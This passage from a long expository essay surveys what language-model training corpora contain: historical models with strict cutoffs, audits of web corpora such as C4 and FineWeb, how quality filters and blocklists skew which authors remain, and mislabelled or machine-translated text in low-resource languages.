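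Researchers estimate a model's effective date by measuring the probability it assigns to descriptions of events from different years. The usual score is −log₂ p(description) divided by the description's length in bytes, so less probable text scores higher. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. For models trained only on old text, the score began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, the score was roughly flat.

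A rising surprise score doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned about the events, because later descriptions also contain newer words. The rise also may not mark a single cutoff date for the model's knowledge. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a classical Chinese model on books selected as earlier than 1840. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. In a series of smaller models, adding later court records to the training text lowered this ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The models with and without these records began to differ in the 1820s, when the records start. Liu concludes that the scores reflect which sources cover a period. A model could therefore have one effective cutoff date for court politics and another for farming.

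The method also doesn't reliably detect modern text in a supposedly old corpus. Liu first used a common rule for dating books, which produced a corpus that effectively ended in 1644 but included twentieth-century material. The revised corpus still contained some later text, and none of the tests on the model detected it.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to later volumes of journals founded before 1913. These volumes had passed the date filter because library catalogues may date a journal by its first issue. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books also introduce later information. Talkie has some details of the Second World War despite its 1930 cutoff.

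Another way to test for leaks is to ask a model directly about events. No historical model correctly described more than 0.9 per cent of events after its cutoff, even by a lenient standard. But by the strict standard, which also required the right year, the best of them, the conversational version of talkie, correctly described only 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff. A model that cannot describe most of what was in its training text may also fail to describe later events that leaked into it.

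### Models trained only on old text

Researchers first built models with strict cutoffs largely for forecasting, because a model that has seen the outcome can appear to predict it. TiMaGPT (2024) is a series of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish corpus and models trained on it, describes this history and several of the larger projects that followed.

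| Model | Training text ends | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | Before 1840 | 1.28 billion characters of classical Chinese |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 54 billion tokens of English |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Before 1918 | 3.1 billion words of Polish |
| Ranke-4B (Göttlich and colleagues) | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion tokens of English |

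Talkie's sources are books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, which allows a direct comparison of what the two kinds of text teach. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested both on questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. They measured how often each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than any of the false or anachronistic alternatives:

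| Type of question | talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing passage | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The ranking changes when models write their own answers. On tasks such as composing a passage for a particular magazine in 1903, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 out of 100 and talkie's conversational version scored 32.9. A large modern model can work out one suitable answer, perhaps after long reasoning, without its probabilities matching those of the period. The modern model is therefore the better choice for producing a convincing imitation, but estimating how likely a remark was in 1910 requires the period's probabilities, and no model in the test reproduced them accurately enough for that.

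Talkie also leans towards the end of its period. The conversational version's answers sounded about 13 years too late on average, probably because publishers produced more books as the century went on. The name "talkie-1930" is misleading, since 1930 is the cutoff for its text and most of the text is earlier.

Most of these models learn mainly from people whose writing was published. Harvard's books make up 97.7 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus, which is weighted towards American publications. The records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, make up only 0.07 per cent of the corpus. They preserve some speech by people who might never have written a book, though a shorthand writer decided what to take down.

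### Studying the psychology of past people

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (2024), Varnum, Baumard and colleagues hope that models trained on historical text can stand in for people who are no longer alive in experiments. A researcher would train a model on a society's letters, fiction and scholarship, then give it the questions that psychologists ask living participants. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) summarizes their case that this method would reveal more than counting words in old books. In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum cited Hewitt and colleagues' success in simulating modern survey experiments.

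That success is encouraging, but researchers could verify it only because living people had answered the same questions, and no such answers exist from 1850. The people who left the most text were also a small and unusual group. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that even their test, drawn from published writing, disproportionately reflects elite experience.

If a tenth of a country's adults write, and 70 per cent of them support a reform that only 30 per cent of the others support, a perfect model of the country's writing would put support at 70 per cent. The true figure would be 34 per cent. Göttlich and colleagues report a broader objection from Ahmad, who argues that the unequal survival and digitization of texts, along with language dominance, can lead historical models to reproduce colonial hierarchies.

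The objection matters less to a historian of educated opinion, who studies the people who wrote, but she still has to account for the effects of post-training. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to grade talkie's answers, and they admit that this shaped its behavior anachronistically. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages.

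For now, the models are more reliable for studying living people's ideas about the past than for studying what people in the past believed. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked each of 240 participants to guess how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations. Those who guessed talkie's judgments became less inclined to think that past generations were more moral than people today. Yakura and colleagues stress that this result does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

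Elections may offer a better check on that, because a vote count includes people who left no writing, at least where they could legally vote. Göttlich and colleagues mention work on using historical models to forecast elections.

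## Who and what is in web corpora

The web has many more authors than any library, but a scraped page rarely comes with reliable information about who wrote it, when or where. To find out whose writing a corpus contains, researchers audit it by sampling pages, inferring something about each one, and comparing the results with a known population.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, audited websites whose creators describe themselves:

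1. They drew a sample. From 24 releases of Common Crawl's archive they took 10.3 million English-language sites that had an "about me" or "about us" page, and picked one other page at random from each site.
2. They inferred attributes from the "about" pages. Software sorted the sites into 50 topics, separated individuals from organisations, found the roles people claimed for themselves (such as "designer" or "mother"), and matched place names to countries.
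3. They estimated the error. In a check of 200 pages by hand, the country that a page mentioned most often was the site's home in 79 per cent of cases.
4. They compared groups. They wanted to know whom filters exclude, so their reference population was the full set of sites before filtering.

An audit of who is missing from the web altogether would need an outside reference, such as a census.

Errors in labeling sites by country distort the counts of small groups most. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sites are American and 100 are Indian, and a method gets one site in ten wrong. It will label 90 American sites as Indian and 10 Indian sites as American, so it will count 180 Indian sites instead of 100. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct the count, but some errors are less regular. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) counted the countries named in collections of image captions from the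 web, and Iceland was named most often in one of them, probably because of repeated content or a quirk in how the collection was made.

Some attributes are very hard to infer. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because people state them less often on such pages and guessing them risks mistakes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) calls it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine an author's identity from a document. Auditors therefore use substitutes, such as dialect for ethnicity or a neighborhood's wealth for a writer's. These can mislead, since a count of African American English will miss a black lawyer who writes her website in standard English.

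Even the date of a page is uncertain. Dodge and colleagues used the day the Internet Archive first saved each address, which was available for about 65 per cent of addresses. By that measure, 92 per cent of the pages came from the decade before the crawl, but an old essay uploaded shortly before the crawl would count as new.

### Who writes for the web

Most people who read a website never write on it. If a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 900 never post, 90 post ten times each and 10 post 200 times each, then one per cent of the members write 69 per cent of the posts. A corpus of posts therefore weights people by how much they write, just as Rao's survey of schoolchildren weighted families by size.

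*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence about who writes the sources that developers trust most. A fairly small group wrote most of Wikipedia. Its editors include too few women and are less likely to come from rural areas, which also get thinner coverage. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are American presidents and one is a woman, the British monarch. Members of racial minorities made up 17 per cent of American newsroom staff in 2018, compared with 37 per cent of the population.

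OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the link got at least three upvotes, which gave those users an unusual influence. In a 2016 survey, 71 per cent of Reddit's users were men and 59 per cent were between 18 and 29. In OpenWebText, an open copy of the GPT-2 corpus, 1 per cent of the sites supply 75 per cent of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. The survey of Reddit is ten years old, but many corpora still include pages from those years.

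By the selection formula, a skewed set of authors distorts what a predictor learns only when the missing people would have written something different. Including them may change an article on childbirth, but probably not one on the boiling point of ethanol.

### What the crawler collects

Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. In August 2023 Common Crawl had a list of 25 billion web addresses, and it says that each crawl processes about three billion pages. The crawler favors central domains, new addresses, and addresses it has not visited for a while. Even so, about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

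The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. The engineer said that the archive holds only a very small part of the web, contrary to the common claim that it contains all of it. Most of the archive is in English, partly because the crawler runs on computers in the United States and many multilingual sites show US visitors the English version.

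A growing number of sites, including the *New York Times*, also refuse the crawler. Facebook has refused it for much longer. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt files put new restrictions on at least 5 per cent of the tokens in three open corpora, and on at least 25 per cent of the tokens from their most important sites. Sites restrict OpenAI's crawlers much more often than those of other developers. A refusal does not delete the copies in earlier crawls, so a corpus that combines many years of crawls could include a newspaper's coverage of 2018 but not of 2025, unless the developer buys a licence.

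Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages in C4, a corpus of 365 million pages that Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl. They found that 51 per cent were in the United States. For every 1,000 pages on American servers, there were 34 on servers in India, 1 in the Philippines, 0.6 in Pakistan and 0.3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

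Those ratios probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia and be counted as American. Lucy and colleagues instead used the places that site owners mention, which gave a country for 63 per cent of sites. National web endings such as ".uk" would have given one for only 10 per cent. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in that order.

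A text's origin is also distinct from its subject. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* found that the United States accounted for 14 to 21 per cent of the identifiable places in four English caption collections. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada, and under-represent African and South American countries. In Japanese captions, Japan came first, so part of the imbalance comes from the choice of language.

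### Sites, topics and formats

The largest source in a corpus can depend on whether you count pages or tokens. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten corpora with the same tools. In C4, the *New York Times* supplies the most pages, but Google's patent site supplies the most tokens, because patents are long. Each makes up less than 0.05 per cent of the corpus. RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, is much more concentrated: over 12 per cent comes from one archive of scientific preprints. About half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, so counting only distinct documents would change the result again.

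Some audits need only a list of web addresses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched the addresses in the FineWeb corpora, also built from Common Crawl, against the sites of state-run media and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. An address is good evidence of who published a page, but this method misses state-media articles reprinted on other sites.

For most of the web, though, a list of sites is not very informative. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 200 billion tokens and found 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. They therefore sorted the pages by content, using 24 topics and 24 formats. A large language model labelled 80,000 pages, a cheaper one labelled a million more, and small classifiers trained on these labels sorted the whole sample.

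Topic and format were almost independent. Both affect what a language model learns. It would learn very different things about delays from a timetable than from a passenger's complaint about the same train. Wettig and colleagues do not treat their categories as the only valid ones, and their labels reproduce any mistakes the large model makes.

### Text that machines wrote

C4 contains machine-written text, although it predates today's chatbots. More than 10 per cent of its Google Patents pages came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, and Google had probably translated most of these by machine. Dodge and colleagues call this share an upper bound on machine translation because some applicants supply their own translations. They expected the share of machine-written text on the web to grow.

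Chatbots have since made it cheap to produce whole websites, and nobody keeps a register of the pages they write. An auditor has to estimate the AI-written share with a detector, and the estimate depends on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose it flags 35 per cent of this year's new pages. If it catches 80 per cent of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, the true share is 40 per cent. If it wrongly flags 15 per cent instead, the true share is about 31 per cent. The share in a corpus may differ from the share on the web, because a crawler that ranks sites by their links may never reach a new site that nobody links to.

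An AI-written page about trains is weaker evidence of how often trains run late than a page written by a passenger, because it mostly repeats the proportions an earlier model learned from its own corpus and adds no new observation.

### Blocklists

C4's builders discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with a version made without this filter. The filter removed 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the tokens, so the discarded pages were on average about three times as long as the others. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, which makes the filter more likely to remove a detailed article on sexual health than a short advertisement.

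Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters. The mostly sexual clusters held only 31 per cent of the pages, and other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. Dodge and colleagues read 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

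They also estimated each page's dialect, with a model that had learned from the locations of 60 million tweets and the ethnic make-up of those places:

| Dialect assigned to the page | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

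The difference in removal rates is large, but it explains little of the scarcity of African American English. Calculated from these figures, the dialect's share of pages was only about 0.11 per cent before the blocklist was applied. Many of its speakers probably write standard English on websites, and a dialect model trained on tweets may miss the dialect in longer texts. C4's builders had already removed any page that their language detector rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English.

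### How a quality filter selects authors

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. To score a page's resemblance to trusted text, it uses logistic regression, a method that adds up a weight for each word or short phrase on the page:

log(q / (1 − q)) = b + Σ w_i x_i.

Here q is the page's quality score, x_i is how often phrase i occurs, w_i is the weight of that phrase, and b is a constant. To set the weights, Gururangan and colleagues used 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as examples of good text, and the same number from random web pages as examples of bad text. A phrase more common in the good examples gets a positive weight. If "senator" were ten times as common there, its weight, taken alone, would be roughly log 10, or 2.3.

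Although the formula uses no information about the author, its scores depend on the topic. Newspapers cover national politics heavily and county fairs rarely, so a student who writes about an election uses more phrases with positive weights than one who writes about a fair. A filter that favors text resembling admired sources therefore also favors people who share the interests and style of those sources' authors.

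Gururangan and colleagues tested the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They expressed scores as percentages and matched each school to official data on its area. The average score rose by one percentage point with:

- an increase of 14 points in the urban share of the population
- an increase of 17 points in the share of adults with degrees
- a doubling of home values
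- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is modest, but they add up. By these figures, a school in a fully urban area where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a home costs 400,000 dollars would score about 9 points higher than a school in an area that is 70 per cent rural, where 20 per cent have degrees and a home costs 100,000 dollars.

Doubling the length of an opinion piece had about the same effect, while writing about Trump and the presidential election instead of food raised its score by 35 points. School and area characteristics explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. That analysis did not control for topic, so some of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what students chose to write about.

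These gaps may not simply reflect better writing at better-funded schools, because the filter's scores matched other measures of quality poorly. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. Scores on 12,100 English exam essays had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and depended mostly on which question the candidate had answered. Among Pulitzer-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction.

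### Ten filters and the people they exclude

Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on pages by their self-described authors. For the filters that give scores, they examined whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10 per cent, and whose would be removed if the developer dropped only the bottom 10 per cent. If a filter ignored the author's role, both rates would be about 10 per cent for every role.

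| Text that the filter rewards | Highest share in the top tenth | Highest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

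These results fit the mechanism, because the pages that filters favour change with the reference text. Topic usually had a stronger effect than the other attributes. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that use a reference text. Unexpectedly, nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, even within the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

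One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language site from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because many East Asian sites sell equipment, and product lists get low English scores wherever they come from. But sites from Asia still got the lowest English scores after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic and length. The detectors misclassified names of people, places and products as another language, and many of the pages also included text in a second language.

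A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores. This is consistent with the school newspaper results, since differences between American neighborhoods can exist without a similar pattern between countries. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in a row, so the combined effect on any group could be larger or smaller.

Newer filters often rely on a language model's judgment. Several of the 16 filters that *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested in an audit of African American Language use a model to rate pages or train a smaller classifier on such ratings. FineWeb-Edu, for example, uses a classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3 and keeps the pages it scores as educational. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 per cent, and that a looser threshold would keep 36 per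 cent. Another popular filter, DCLM-fasttext, favours pages that resemble a collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, so it would probably also give high scores to AI-written web pages.

### What filtering improves

Developers filter because it works by the measures they use. Unfiltered web text is full of menus, error messages and spam. Even in C4, after cleaning, Elazar and colleagues found ten question marks in a row about nine million times. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of text from the same pool and gave them nine standard tests of knowledge and common sense:

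| How the training pages were chosen | Average test score | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| At random, after basic cleaning | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| At random, with FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| At random, with DCLM-fasttext's mix of topics and formats | 52.8% | 12.5 |

Both filters raised the test scores. FineWeb-Edu's gain came mostly from changing the mix of topics and formats, since random pages in the same proportions gave 84 per cent of it. For DCLM-fasttext the figure was only 35 per cent, so it must also pick out better pages within each category. This is a point in favor of filtering, because a filter can choose the clearest pages about gardening without including fewer pages about gardening.

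In the last column, perplexity rises from 12.1 to 14.7, which means that the model gave the actual next token about 18 per cent less probability on a typical prediction. The model that passed more tests was therefore worse at predicting unseen text. Some of that decline may be harmless, since few users need a good prediction of spam. Separate perplexity figures for each group of authors would distinguish spam from the pages of quilters and home inspectors, which an overall average cannot do.

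As with Olmo 3, the best mixture depended on the tests. Wettig and colleagues found that the best mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions, had much more science, history and health, while the best for HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, had more pages on hobbies, fashion and beauty. FineWeb-Edu lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.5 points. None of the nine tests measures whether a model's probabilities match how often things happen or suit the people whose pages the filter removed.

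### Corpora that outsiders cannot audit

All of these audits depended on somebody publishing the corpus or enough detail to rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of the training data for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and Baack reports that Meta withheld the same kind of information for Llama 2. Outsiders cannot audit such a corpus, but they can prompt a model to continue a passage. An exact continuation suggests that the passage was in the training text, but it does not show what share of the corpus came from that source. A failure does not show that the passage was absent, because models cannot reproduce most of their training text word for word.

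Hayase and others, cited by Wettig and colleagues, have estimated the mix of text in a private corpus from the rules a model's developer uses to split text into tokens, since these rules depend on which strings of letters are common. This method can show roughly how much of the text belongs to each broad category, but not who wrote it or which pages a filter discarded. Audits of C4 and FineWeb are the best available substitute for auditing a closed corpus, but they apply to it only as far as its builders made similar choices. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, so even the pages they start from may be different.

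## What text exists in low-resource languages

German and Telugu, a language of southern India, each have very roughly 90 million native speakers, or about 1 per cent of the world's population. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus of web text in languages other than English, built from 96 Common Crawl releases. German makes up about 7.5 per cent of the corpus and Telugu 0.07 per cent.

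A low-resource language has little digital text compared with its number of speakers. This table divides the number of words in FineWeb2 by rounded estimates of the number of native speakers:

| Language | Native speakers | Words in FineWeb2 | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 350,000 | 1.7 billion | 4,800 |
| Danish | 6 million | 28 billion | 4,700 |
| German | 90 million | 262 billion | 2,900 |
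| Hindi | 345 million | 11 billion | 32 |
| Bengali | 240 million | 6.2 billion | 26 |
| Telugu | 90 million | 0.9 billion | 10 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 0.24 billion | 7 |

Latin has 715 million words of text, more than Swahili, which tens of millions of people speak. English has even more. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, found English on 49.7 per cent of the sites whose language it could determine, though only about one person in twenty grew up speaking English.

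The size of the gap depends on the unit. Telugu letters take up three bytes each and most German letters take one, so measuring by storage overstates the amount of Telugu. Counting tokens overstates it even more, because Meta's Llama 3 splits a Telugu word into about ten tokens and an English word into 1.4. Word counts probably understate Telugu a little, since one Telugu word can express what takes several words in German. These differences are far too small to explain a ratio of nearly 300 to 1.

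People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most have far less text than Telugu. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of a language and a script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

### Reading a hundred lines

Even these counts are accurate only if the text is in the language on its label. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, to check five public multilingual corpora. The volunteers read a random sample of up to 100 lines for each language and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as a string of product codes. In the three corpora that paired sentences with translations, they also marked wrong translations.

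Of the 205 samples, 15 contained no correct sentence, and 87 were less than half correct. Kreutzer and colleagues concentrated on the smallest languages in each corpus, so these proportions do not apply to all languages. But they told the volunteers to be forgiving, so the true quality of the samples may be lower. Some volunteers did not know the language they were checking and used dictionaries and web searches. In one corpus, their judgments of whether a line was correct matched those of proficient speakers 79 per cent of the time.

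Developers had missed these problems partly because they looked at averages. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, 72 per cent of sentences were correct when every audited language counted equally, and 93 per cent when languages were weighted by size. The eight largest languages, whose text was nearly all correct, made up 63 per cent of mC4's sentences. But much of the text labelled as Shona, from Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of the text labelled as Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana.

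### Why small languages collect other languages' pages

A program called a language identifier decides which language a page is in, usually from short sequences of letters. As with the websites that auditors sorted by country, mistakes distort the smallest groups most. Let x be the language's true share of all pages, r the share of its pages that the program recognizes, and f the share of all other pages that the program wrongly assigns to it. Then the share of pages with that label that really are in the language is

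x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f).

Suppose 1,000 of 100 million pages are in a particular language, and a program recognizes 95 per cent of them but also wrongly selects one in a thousand of the other pages. It will select 950 correct pages and about 100,000 wrong ones, so less than 1 per cent of the resulting corpus will be in the language. On a test with equal numbers of pages in that language and in others, about 99.9 per cent of the pages the same program selects would be correct.

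Penedo and colleagues' process labelled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. That was more text than their finished corpus has for German, and most of it was English and German. One of their filters keeps a page only if it has at least two very common words of the language, which should have removed most of this text. But they had compiled the list of common words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied in many English articles to translate later, so the list included English words. With a list from a cleaned copy of that Wikipedia, the filter removed more than 99 per cent of the text.

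They also compiled lists of words that occur almost only in one language. For languages with signs of heavy contamination, they kept a page only if it contained at least one such word or its web address suggested a connection with the language. Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents for each of three languages:

| Language | Correct before this step | Correct after it | Share of correct documents kept |
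|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2% | 27% | 95% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 89% |

The finished corpus lists 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic. If only 4.1 per cent of them are genuine, it really has about 35 million. It also lists 506 million words of Middle High German, a form of German that went out of use around 1500. That is twice as many as it lists for Amharic, and most of them are surely mislabelled.

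Stricter language identifiers can clean up a corpus but may remove almost all of its text. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a more powerful identifier on a corpus of paired translations. The share of correct sentences in Lingala, a language of central Africa, rose from 8 to 80 per cent, but the corpus shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and lost half of its correct sentences.

### Scripture and encyclopedias

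In 70 per cent of FineWeb2's language-script combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites devoted to the Bible or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible sites account for most of this. Missionaries have long translated scripture into languages with little other printed text, and sites such as ebible.org now publish these translations for free.

The language identifier probably adds to the imbalance. Developers train it on known examples of each language, and for many languages, the only clean examples come from the Bible. An identifier trained only on scripture is likely to recognize the language more easily in a psalm than in an argument about football. Religious text may therefore make up a larger share of the corpus than of what speakers put online.

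Wikipedia can be as important a source of text in a small language as the Bible. *Enthusiasm Was Never the Problem* (2026), an editor's post on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog, describes the edition in Western Armenian, a language of the Armenian diaspora that no state administers. About 45 regular editors maintain some 15,100 articles, which the post calls plausibly the largest openly licensed body of text in the language. The editors' interests therefore affect which vocabulary a language model learns. If they write more about churches than about chemistry, the model will see more Western Armenian words for churches.

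But a large Wikipedia edition may contain very little human writing. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has a Wikipedia with more than six million articles. According to Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), one program, Lsjbot, created almost all of them, and the edition has very few human editors. A corpus builder who judged languages by article count would mistake Cebuano for one of the best documented in the world.

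Machine translation has had a similar effect on other Wikipedia editions. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40 and 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that over two thirds of the pages with more than several sentences included machine-translated passages. Kenneth Wehr deleted almost everything in the Greenlandic edition when he took it over.

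These are estimates by people who know the editions, and the volunteers' figures could be very inaccurate. Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by the founder of a project that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, gives some evidence of the errors an uncorrected translation is likely to contain. Translators drafted 119 articles with AI and then revised them. They changed 27 per cent of the machine's text, and 5 to 6 per cent of the errors altered the meaning. Machine translation is usually worse for languages with little text, so I expect an unrevised article in Inuktitut to have more errors than these drafts.

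The errors can also spread to later models, because developers use Wikipedia to train translation programs, language identifiers and language models. A translation program trained on bad articles can translate badly, and an editor may then use it to write another article.

### One article in eight languages

Few web pages outside Wikipedia come with a record of how they were translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation by counting how many languages a sentence appears in. They started with sentence pairs that a program had matched by meaning, in pages crawled between December 2017 and February 2020. They then merged pairs that shared a sentence, so if "hello" was paired with the Spanish "hola" and the Portuguese "olá", all three went into one group. This produced 2.2 billion groups, containing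 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

Of the sentences for which the program found a translation, 57 per cent had versions in three or more languages. The program found a translation for only 9.4 per cent of English sentences. In the ten languages with the most text, the average group of translations covered 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least.

Companies seldom pay people to translate a text into eight languages, but software can add a language at almost no cost. Translation quality scores fit this explanation, averaging 74.5 on an automatic scale for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. But Thompson and colleagues measured quality only between large languages, such as German and Chinese, so the evidence that machine translation produced much of the web in smaller languages is indirect. People have also translated the Bible into hundreds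 of languages, but scripture can't explain most of the pattern because religion accounted for only 5.4 per cent of the English sentences in the largest groups.

Sentences translated into many languages also covered different subjects. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5 per cent of the sentences with one translation and 40.1 per cent of those in eight or more languages. Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 of the sentences in eight or more languages and found that most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so someone probably wrote the articles in English and machine-translated them to earn advertising money in more countries.

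Common Crawl may exaggerate the pattern, because its crawler follows links and websites often link to their own translations. Thompson and colleagues also caution that they do not expect the trend to extend to languages that translation software does not support. Such software has since come to support more languages. The Wikimedia Foundation's translation service, launched in 2023, covers more than 200 languages and was the first machine translation available for over 70 of them, according to Diff's post on small wikis.

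### What a predictor learns from this text

A model uses the language of a prompt, like any other part of the prompt, to predict what comes next. Suppose 1,000 pages in some language mention a boat. Translated advice for leisure sailors makes up 800 of them, and people who fish for a living wrote the other 200. Given the start of a sentence about a boat, a perfect predictor of these pages will assign much higher probability to insurance and marinas than to nets, even if nearly every speaker who owns a boat fishes. Similarly, if the only long text in a Papuan language is the New Testament, a model of that language would be better at predicting text about shepherds in Galilee than text about gardens in the highlands.

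This follows from the selection formula for a model trained on one language. Most models learn many languages at once, and they can express in Telugu what they learned from English. That helps with subjects like chemistry, where the facts are the same everywhere, but it is also another way for a model to pick up assumptions that fit other countries. If a model answers a Telugu question about renting a flat with advice that suits Chicago, the advice could have come from pages translated into Telugu or from English pages.

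Some experimental evidence suggests that mislabelled text harms models. Penedo and colleagues trained a series of small models on Swahili pages, each time discarding more of the pages to which the language identifier gave the lowest confidence scores. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the model trained on all the pages scored 8.8. Discarding 64 per cent of the text raised the score to 10.9, and discarding 70 per cent raised it to 11.6. For Hindi, where the identifier presumably made fewer mistakes, discarding half the text lowered the score from 9.7 to 8.7. The tests covered reading, knowledge and common sense, so they don't show whether the settings or opinions in the models' writing changed.

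Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit results with the quality of an existing translation model in 21 languages. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the number of correct sentences. This suggests that both the share of correct sentences and the amount of text matter, but the languages also differ in other ways, such as how closely they resemble English.

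There is less evidence about the effects of translated text. Thompson and colleagues expect it to make models less fluent and more likely to invent facts, but they did not train any models to test this. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the translated pages, then ask speakers to judge where each model's stories seem to take place.

One anecdote shows how hard it is to identify a cause without such a test. At a workshop described in Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), the organisers asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate a Chinese paragraph into Seediq, an Indigenous language of Taiwan, using the Seediq Wikipedia as a reference. Speakers found the result mostly understandable, but it mixed features of different dialects. The source text could be mixed, since four dialect communities share one language label, but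 the organisers point out that their prompt may also have been too vague.

### What newer collections can add

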